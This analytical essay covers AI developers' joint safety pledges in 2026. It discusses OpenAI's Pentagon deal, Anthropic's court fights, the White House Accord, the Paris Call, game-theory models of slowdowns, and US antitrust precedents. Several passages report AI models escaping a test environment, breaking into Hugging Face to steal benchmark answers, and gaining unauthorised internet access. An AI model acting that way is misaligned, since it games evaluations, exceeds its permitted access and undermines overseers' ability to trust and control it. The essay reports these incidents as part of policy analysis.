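Critics think OpenAI removed the pressure on the Pentagon just when it mattered. The Decoder argued that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused, the Pentagon would have been left with only xAI, whose models were weaker. In this view, OpenAI's separate deal undercut Anthropic and the whole industry's bargaining power.

The timing gives this some support. Pentagon officials had begun working on an alternative with OpenAI as the talks with Anthropic got worse, so when they let those talks fail, they probably knew they would soon have another capable supplier. The Pentagon also needed months to phase out Claude. If no comparable developer had been willing to sign, ending the contract would have been much riskier.

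The critics' argument also depends on two unproven assumptions. The first is that Google would have refused too, though the terms it accepted in April suggest that it might not have. The second is that the Pentagon would have given in to the three companies rather than try to compel them. It had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, against Anthropic alone. Trump and Hegseth had also turned the dispute into a public test of who controls the military, which would have made backing down embarrassing.

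The additions of 2 March do not fit either side's account well. The Pentagon made its clearest concession on bought data after it had signed with OpenAI, when, according to the critics' theory, it should have been under less pressure. But it made that concession because customers, employees and commentators had attacked OpenAI's first text, so the improvement owed little to the quiet cooperation that OpenAI was recommending. I think OpenAI's deal weakened Anthropic's position, and that a joint refusal would have had a fair chance of winning better wording but a poor chance of making the Pentagon drop its lawful-use rule.

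### Consequences up to December 2026

The backlash against OpenAI is the effect most clearly due to its deal. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude overtook it to become the most popular app in Apple's App Store. But Anthropic's refusal and Trump's attack on the company had also won it sympathy, so the deal can't account for all of Claude's rise. A few days at the top of a download chart is also weak evidence of how many customers left OpenAI for good. Fortune reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the controversy. Employees of rival developers, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic.

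Google attracted much less criticism when it signed two months later, although its terms were weaker. An anonymous DeepMind researcher thought the company was hoping people had moved on and would accept such contracts as "the new normal". Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed. OpenAI's deal probably made it easier for Google to follow, at least by reducing the damage to its reputation. But Google had been negotiating with the Pentagon since February and had dropped its own pledge long before that, so it might well have signed anyway.

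OpenAI's deal did not cause the action against Anthropic. The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk before OpenAI signed, and Trump's order to federal agencies came hours before Altman's announcement. At most, the deal could have made the threat easier to carry out.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the one made under a law aimed at the risk that an "adversary" might compromise military systems, and found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this second designation covers risks from "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent.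 The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety. The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, but neither explanation involved OpenAI.

*D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, suggests that the appeals ruling might let the government use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with military plans. If so, refusing becomes riskier for every developer, including any that might have joined Anthropic in a future dispute.

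On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

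Anthropic's business with the rest of the government has grown. On 27 October it announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. The agreement gives federal, state and local bodies a 40 percent discount on Claude, with no minimum spending. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 government organisations use Claude and that weekly users of its government version had risen about eightfold since February.

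That growth shows that the blacklisting, which Trump had announced as a government-wide ban, had by the autumn shrunk to something closer to a ban by one department. That department is still Anthropic's opponent in court, and the October agreement left its designation of Anthropic in place. The growth doesn't show that refusing was good for business. Until the end of October agencies could get Claude for $1 per user, and the General Services Administration has pursued similar pricing with OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. The California ruling may also have contributed to the growth, since it covers related actions by other agencies.

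## How exposed are AI developers' joint safety pledges to side agreements?

Anthropic and OpenAI never agreed on what they were refusing the Pentagon, which is partly why outsiders still argue about whether OpenAI broke a joint refusal. Developers' safety pledges are easier to check because the companies have published them and have often signed the same text. Most of these pledges concern tests, reports and committees. A developer can keep them and still sign almost any contract, so a customer or government has little reason to pay it to abandon them. A promise to withhold a model or delay training it is more exposed to side agreements, because customers and investors lose something while the developer waits.

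### Pledges made before 2026

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to make sure products are safe before releasing them (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in 2024.

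Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was about half the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and most companies scored zero on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The scores cover only what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights without saying so lost points. Even so, these companies did less than they had promised without anyone offering them a deal.

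The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were stricter. Each promised to publish the levels of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. That is a joint refusal, but each company sets its own limits. A developer that wants a contract for a risky model could raise its limit and call this a policy update, and the other companies would then have to argue about whether it had broken the pledge. Several companies had published no limits by the agreed deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025.

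In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty. The Act applies to all of these companies, so Meta gave up a convenient way to show compliance but did not escape the Act's duties. If the Commission enforces the Act evenly, the companies that signed lose little from Meta's refusal. They would have more reason to object to a side agreement in which the Commission privately accepted weaker safeguards from Meta than the code requires of them.

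### Frameworks that let a developer follow its rivals

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Several frameworks have contained conditional pledges, which bind the company only while its rivals take similar care.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little danger if a rival's unprotected model already posed a serious one. If it used the exception, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government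 to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it thinks that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

These clauses resemble thresholds in a cascade. A single release by a careless rival frees the other developers to weaken their safeguards but doesn't oblige them to. A government that wanted weaker safeguards from every developer might therefore need to persuade only one, provided its model was capable enough to count. OpenAI's clause limits how far its safeguards could fall. If they rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a model with safeguards of 4, OpenAI could go down to 5 but not to 3. That limit still depends on the least careful capable developer, so if the rival later drops to 2, OpenAI's limit falls too.

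There is a reasonable case for such exceptions. If a dangerous model is already on sale, a developer that keeps expensive safeguards on an equivalent one may lose customers without making anyone much safer. Developers must also announce any change, so rivals don't have to guess whether one of them has used the exception. But the company that decides whether a rival's model is comparable is the same one that would benefit from loosening its rules.

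### What developers promised in 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers began to talk seriously about slowing down together. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its own code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight.

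In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. A week later, on 28 July, employees of several developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signers wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed for a slowdown.

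Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed on 12 September and set out three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, backed the call the same day.

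The table separates what companies said they would do from what they thought somebody should do. No court can enforce any of the promises in the middle column.

| Statement | Promises about the company's own conduct | Proposals and endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July; endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic | None | Government support for tools to slow AI development |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Shared limits on pace; international coordination |
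| Replies by Altman, Musk and Hassabis, 12 September | None | Support for Amodei's call |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee and regular meetings | Possible laws later |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Public reporting of risks, outside evaluation, ways to shut systems down | Common methods of evaluation and early warning |
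| Anthropic, 30 November | Delay of at least six weeks; 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in capabilities research | Federal legislation |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Described a pause it had already made | Limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence; common standards |

The letter had prominent supporters, but it did not commit them to anything. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Amodei signed it personally. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they wanted to be able to pause later rather than to pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A developer could therefore endorse the letter in July and start its largest ever training run in August without contradicting itself.

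The signatures are also stronger evidence of what some companies would do than of what others would. Mowshowitz quotes a count in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. A substantial number of Meta employees signed, including the company's chief scientist, but Mowshowitz described SpaceX, which owns xAI, as conspicuously missing.

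### The White House Accord

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" came closest to a joint promise by the main American developers. President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI.

The signatories agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether the models break into computer systems. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of each company's board receives both sets of findings. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

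How firmly the companies promised this is debatable. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the document has no legal weight and that companies "should" adopt the four layers of control. But IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a later sentence in which the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that wanted to do less could cite the word "should", though its critics could answer with the later sentence. Trump called the document "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles.

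NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the Accord has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. A developer could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply. Suppose a government department wants a new model urgently and tells one developer that a short internal review will do. The developer might say its auditor was satisfied, and the other developers would have no agreed standard to cite in objecting. They could raise the matter at their regular meetings, but would probably learn of it only if somebody told them.

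The government supports the controls as a signatory, but it is also a large customer and can decide which models reach the market. Over the summer, the administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another, as Nolan reports. In August the main developers accepted a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes rules that smaller developers have not been allowed to see. The government could offer one company a faster review, which would be a valuable favour, and because the rules are private, rivals could hardly distinguish it from a routine approval.

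The Accord requires little that its signatories had not already promised. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently agreed to embed outside evaluators. The Center thinks the regular meetings could matter most, if they let companies discuss safety without violating antitrust law. The Accord also sets no limit on how fast companies train or release models, so a signatory that speeds up isn't breaking it.

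Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, Microsoft did sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France organised. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the other companies that signed as Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The governments of France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed.

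Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had all signed the Accord but are not on this list. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both. The US Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, but neither the United States nor China joined.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers who signed agreed to publicly disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build ways to shut them down. Governments and developers also promised to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including those where people might lose control of an AI system. Signatories will publish evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public collection, unless the results are sensitive.

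The absences matter more for an alert system than for testing, because the Accord already requires Google and Meta to find an outside auditor. If a Google model escapes its test environment and Google has no duty to warn the others, OpenAI may not learn of the flaw until its own model escapes the same way.

Under the Paris Call, a side agreement might be a contract that commits a developer, at a customer's request, to keep a model's weaknesses confidential. The developer could classify the results as sensitive and leave them out of the public collection. One omission would do little harm, and other developers would have no obvious reason to stop publishing. After many omissions, though, a developer that still published everything would be giving its rivals information and getting little back.

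BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The call is open to new signatories, so Google and Meta could still join.

### Why a slowdown is harder to keep than a refused contract

When OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, Anthropic lost a customer, but its models did not fall behind OpenAI's as a result. But if Anthropic stops training while OpenAI continues, it may lose ground every day. Suppose one developer is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by six weeks. If the rival works at its normal pace and nothing makes up for the lost time, the lead falls to 18 days. A second six-week delay would put the developer 24 days behind.

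A pledge to wait only while in the lead protects a developer from this, but it also limits the wait to the length of the lead, which is 60 days in this example. The pledge ends just when two developers have become equally capable and are most tempted to rush.

Rivals can usually learn that a company has signed a contract, even if the terms are secret, but they have much more trouble seeing whether it is training a model. At a conference in November, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic was developing AI safely. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, he answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing", and called the result a race "in the fog of war".

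The repeated game from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose each round is a month. A developer earns 3 a month if everyone holds back, 4 if it secretly races while the others hold back, and 1 once everyone is racing. If the others discover the breach after *T* months and then race too, the cheat has gained 1 a month for *T* months and loses 2 a month from then on. With discount factor δ, keeping the pledge is at least as good if

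δ^*T* ≥ 1/3.

| Months before the others notice | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

A developer that believes there is a 20 percent chance each month that someone will win the race for good has a monthly discount factor of at most 0.8, because it may never receive later rewards. That developer would gain from cheating if it could go undetected for five months. Many people in the industry expect AI to transform AI development soon, so a low discount factor may be realistic.

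Embedded evaluators could greatly shorten the delay before discovery. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. METR, the evaluation group he gave as an example, was among those OpenAI brought in that November. An evaluator with access to several developers could in principle confirm to each that the others had not begun a forbidden training run, without revealing their technical secrets. But the developers would have to agree on which runs are forbidden and let the evaluator report them. At present, evaluators mainly examine one company at a time.

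The opposing party is also harder to identify. No single buyer is demanding that developers train faster. Customers pay for the best model available, and investors want growth. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay. OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety, which spares it one source of pressure. Governments may want their own country to win; at the signing of the Accord, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins."

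Any of these parties could make a side agreement with one developer. A large customer might pay extra for guaranteed access to a new model by a certain date, or an investor might release money only when training starts. But a developer can also leave a slowdown without such an offer, by continuing its work and profiting from the market. A rule about disclosing contracts would therefore reveal only some of the departures. If competition already divides the developers, a party that opposes the slowdown doesn't need to offer one of them a deal.

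### Has one developer's restraint led others to follow?

Amodei argues that competition can also push companies towards safety, and calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

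The spread of embedded evaluators is consistent with this. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI made a similar promise within weeks, and the Accord called for outside auditors across the industry. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and California's attorney general sued it over the incident on the same day in November that it named its evaluators.

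There is less evidence that anyone has followed a rival in slowing down. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. PYMNTS's headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasts OpenAI with Meta. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation again in September, after another internal model got unauthorised access to the internet, and said the pause had hurt its competitive position. In both months OpenAI was dealing with problems in its own systems, so a rival without the same problems had no particular reason to stop.

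Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company moved pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. A few hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards at each stage. They did not match Anthropic's six-week delay, but asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

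Amodei's experience with hiring is a better reason to expect companies to copy each other's audits than their delays. Recruits can see that a company uses outside evaluators, and using them does not give rivals extra time, as a delay does. Recruits who want to work on the most capable models may even dislike a delay.

### Critics and the developers' replies

Some critics think the pledges ask for too little. In a clause-by-clause critique of the July letter, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, called it "softpedaling". Soares objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" blurred today's problems with the possibility of AI replacing humanity, and doubted that better security or oversight could control a machine that improves itself. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the vagueness, arguing that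 a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures from senior staff. More people will sign a joint refusal if its text is ambiguous, but they may not discover that they disagree until one of them has to act on it.

Others object that nobody enforces the promises. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris Call but told Global News that it would fail without regulators, "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The scores for the 2023 commitments support this, though they also show that some companies did much more than others without being forced to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

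The developers largely accept the point about enforcement. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development, and argues that only legislation would make everyone comply. OpenAI asks for common standards for similar reasons. If compliance is compulsory, a developer no longer has to trust its rivals' promises, and a customer can't get around the rules by offering one developer a contract.

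That exposes the companies to the opposite accusation, that they want rules that suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Established developers can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, so the suspicion isn't unreasonable. But in passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop most stricter state laws, and insists that companies that follow the new rules should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. A company writing rules purely for its own benefit would probably have asked for protection from both the state laws and the liability.

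Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that Anthropic races to build superintelligence while urging everyone to show restraint. Amodei admits a "real tension" here, writing that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz replies that it has done so sometimes but not always, and that by Amodei's own account a company in second place can also set an example.

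The size of the sacrifice is some guide to how serious a pledge is. A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a letter, and little more by naming a board committee. Six weeks without pretraining is a large sacrifice, although smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. By then rivals will have had six weeks to catch up, and Anthropic alone will decide whether its security is good enough.

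## Does antitrust law let rivals refuse together and punish the one that leaves?

Competing companies can break the law by refusing something together, even if most people would admire their reasons. In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would ban most business contracts, so courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the rule of reason, examining the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to competition. But some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' justifications. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

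Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so it does not stop a developer from deciding alone to turn down a contract or halt training. A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone, or to make others refuse. Some group boycotts are illegal per se, and the Supreme Court has changed which ones more than once.

### Refusing a government buyer

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is uncomfortably close to the Pentagon dispute. About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly defended poor people, and the city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. Within about two weeks the criminal courts were near collapse and the city agreed to $35. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, took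 action against the lawyers, and the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se. The lawyers had argued that low pay meant poor representation for their clients, but the Court replied that they could lobby and publicise their cause, not withhold their services together to raise their own pay.

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed in February 2026 that none of them would sign the Pentagon's lawful-use clause. They too would have been competing sellers withholding their services from a government until it changed its terms. They would have wanted limits on use instead of money, which probably helps their case but may not be enough. In 1986 the Court ruled on a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers checking whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said that patients would suffer if insurers relied on X-rays alone. The Court declined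 to apply the per se rule but still found the agreement illegal, because the insurers wanted something that competing dentists might have supplied. Competing AI developers might likewise have accepted the lawful-use clause.

OpenAI's reported belief that it could not consult Anthropic about contract terms was therefore cautious but defensible. Companies that jointly refuse military work are refusing part of the same government that enforces the Sherman Act. Since 1990, the United States has also been able to claim triple damages when it is the injured buyer.

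The developers' best answer is *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to press for desegregation, black police officers and other changes. Volunteers outside the shops noted which black customers went in, and organisers read the names aloud at church meetings and printed them. A state court ordered the boycotters to pay the merchants $1.25 million. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott, including publishing the names, and that the merchants could recover only losses caused by violence.

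Developers that refuse to assist mass surveillance could also say that they are taking a political stand. But the residents of Claiborne County were customers, not competing sellers, and in the trial lawyers' case the Court stressed that the residents had sought no special advantage for themselves. Political motives don't always protect sellers. Also in 1982, the Court ruled against dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, though under labour law. If developers jointly refused and asked for no money, their case would fall between these precedents, and the result would be hard to predict.

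*Claiborne* is less helpful to developers that agree to slow their training, because they would be restricting what they sell to everybody and each would face somewhat less competition from its rivals.

### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement to limit output is a classic per se offence. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause looks like one, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Even a court that applied the rule of reason might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public, and the Supreme Court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

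Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. The distinction is reasonable but imperfect, because an unsafe bridge also endangers drivers who never hired the engineer.

The legal risk depends largely on how a pause works. Under a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to stop. A signed agreement to stop carries the highest risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than an agreement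 among the developers, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

A unilateral promise can also become an agreement when a rival accepts it. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a promise only to stop competing might be unilateral, but that a rival would presumably have to consent to being assisted. The two companies would then have an agreement.

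### Punishing the member that leaves

In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Guild, an association of dress designers and manufacturers, wanted to stop other firms from copying its members' designs, so members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, over half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supply. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined any member that sold to a blacklisted shop. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order to stop. It treated this enforcement system as part of the offence, describing the Guild as in effect a private government with its own courts. It also held that even illegal copying would not have justified the boycott.

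A pact among AI developers with inspectors, a panel to judge breaches and fines for leaving would look much like the Guild's, whether the members had agreed to refuse a military use or to slow their training. The Guild also depended on retailers for its success, and developers might similarly ask chip makers or cloud companies to stop supplying a developer that raced ahead. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed the White House Accord along with five executives from its customers or rivals, so developers could easily make such a request but would find it very hard to defend under antitrust law.

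*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave groups more room to discipline their members. A buying cooperative of about a hundred office-supply shops expelled a member without a hearing, which cost the shop its share of the cooperative's profits. The Court did not treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because such cooperatives can help small shops compete with large ones. It held that the per se rule applies to an expulsion only if the group has market power or controls something that a business needs to compete.

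That could protect developers that jointly run a testing laboratory or a system for warning one another about incidents, and expel a member for breaking the rules. The protection would depend partly on how important the scheme had become. If the Pentagon bought only models the laboratory had certified, expulsion would shut a developer out of the market, and the other members' legal position would be much weaker.

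| Response to a developer that leaves | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each rival criticises it, or decides alone to stop working with it | Low |
| Its customers boycott it for political reasons | Low, as long as they are peaceful and do not compete with it |
| Members expel it from a shared testing scheme | Moderate; higher if it cannot compete without the scheme |
| Members fine it under a joint agreement | High if the agreement itself restrains competition |
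| Members get suppliers to cut it off | Very high |

The measures that would do most to keep a developer from leaving are near the bottom of the table. Felstead makes the same point about a pause, arguing that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors would make it work but would also prove that the companies had an agreement. Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by making separate promises, with no duty to one another and no penalties. A rival then has little to lose by leaving except its reputation. However, the customers who abandoned ChatGPT in early 2026 showed that outsiders can impose a penalty that competitors could not arrange without that risk.

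### When separate statements add up to an agreement

Companies can form an agreement without signing anything. In a 1939 case, the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight, which asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors accepted the main demands. The Supreme Court had no direct proof that they had spoken to one another, but it inferred a conspiracy because each had joined the plan knowing that it needed the others.

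A public offer to cooperate can also create antitrust risk, even if no rival responds. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive described on a call with investors how it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. Valassis settled. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. That statement has a similar form, but it concerns safety instead of price. Conditional pledges are useful in a stag hunt because the other players learn from them what it would take to cooperate, and a lawyer may read them as an invitation to agree for the same reason.

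Two rulings from the autumn of 2026 show what can let an antitrust case proceed, though neither found that anyone had broken the law. In September a federal judge in Illinois let buyers of cardboard pursue twelve manufacturers over a series of price rises. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge relied partly on public announcements made shortly before closely timed increases. In November a judge in northern California allowed a suit in which consumers allege that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cut the supply of memory chips together. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports that when the companies argued that rivals naturally watch one another like hawks, the judge answered that these looked more like "hawks flying in formation".

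### The suit against four developers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in the same California district. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown, that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July employees' letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier (Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws'*).

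The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning against the engineers. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

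The plaintiffs' case is weakest on what the companies agreed to do. Amodei's essay called for limits that developers had yet to negotiate, and the three replies endorsed the idea without promising to delay anything. The cardboard and chip makers, by contrast, had allegedly changed their prices or output in parallel. When Anthropic announced a delay in November, OpenAI did not match it, which is hard to reconcile with an existing pact. However, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he described this as ordinary safety cooperation, like that of airlines. The plaintiffs will presumably want to know whether the companies discussed the pace of development in those talks.

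SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other defendants and take its part of the dispute to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling did not settle whether the four companies had agreed to anything.

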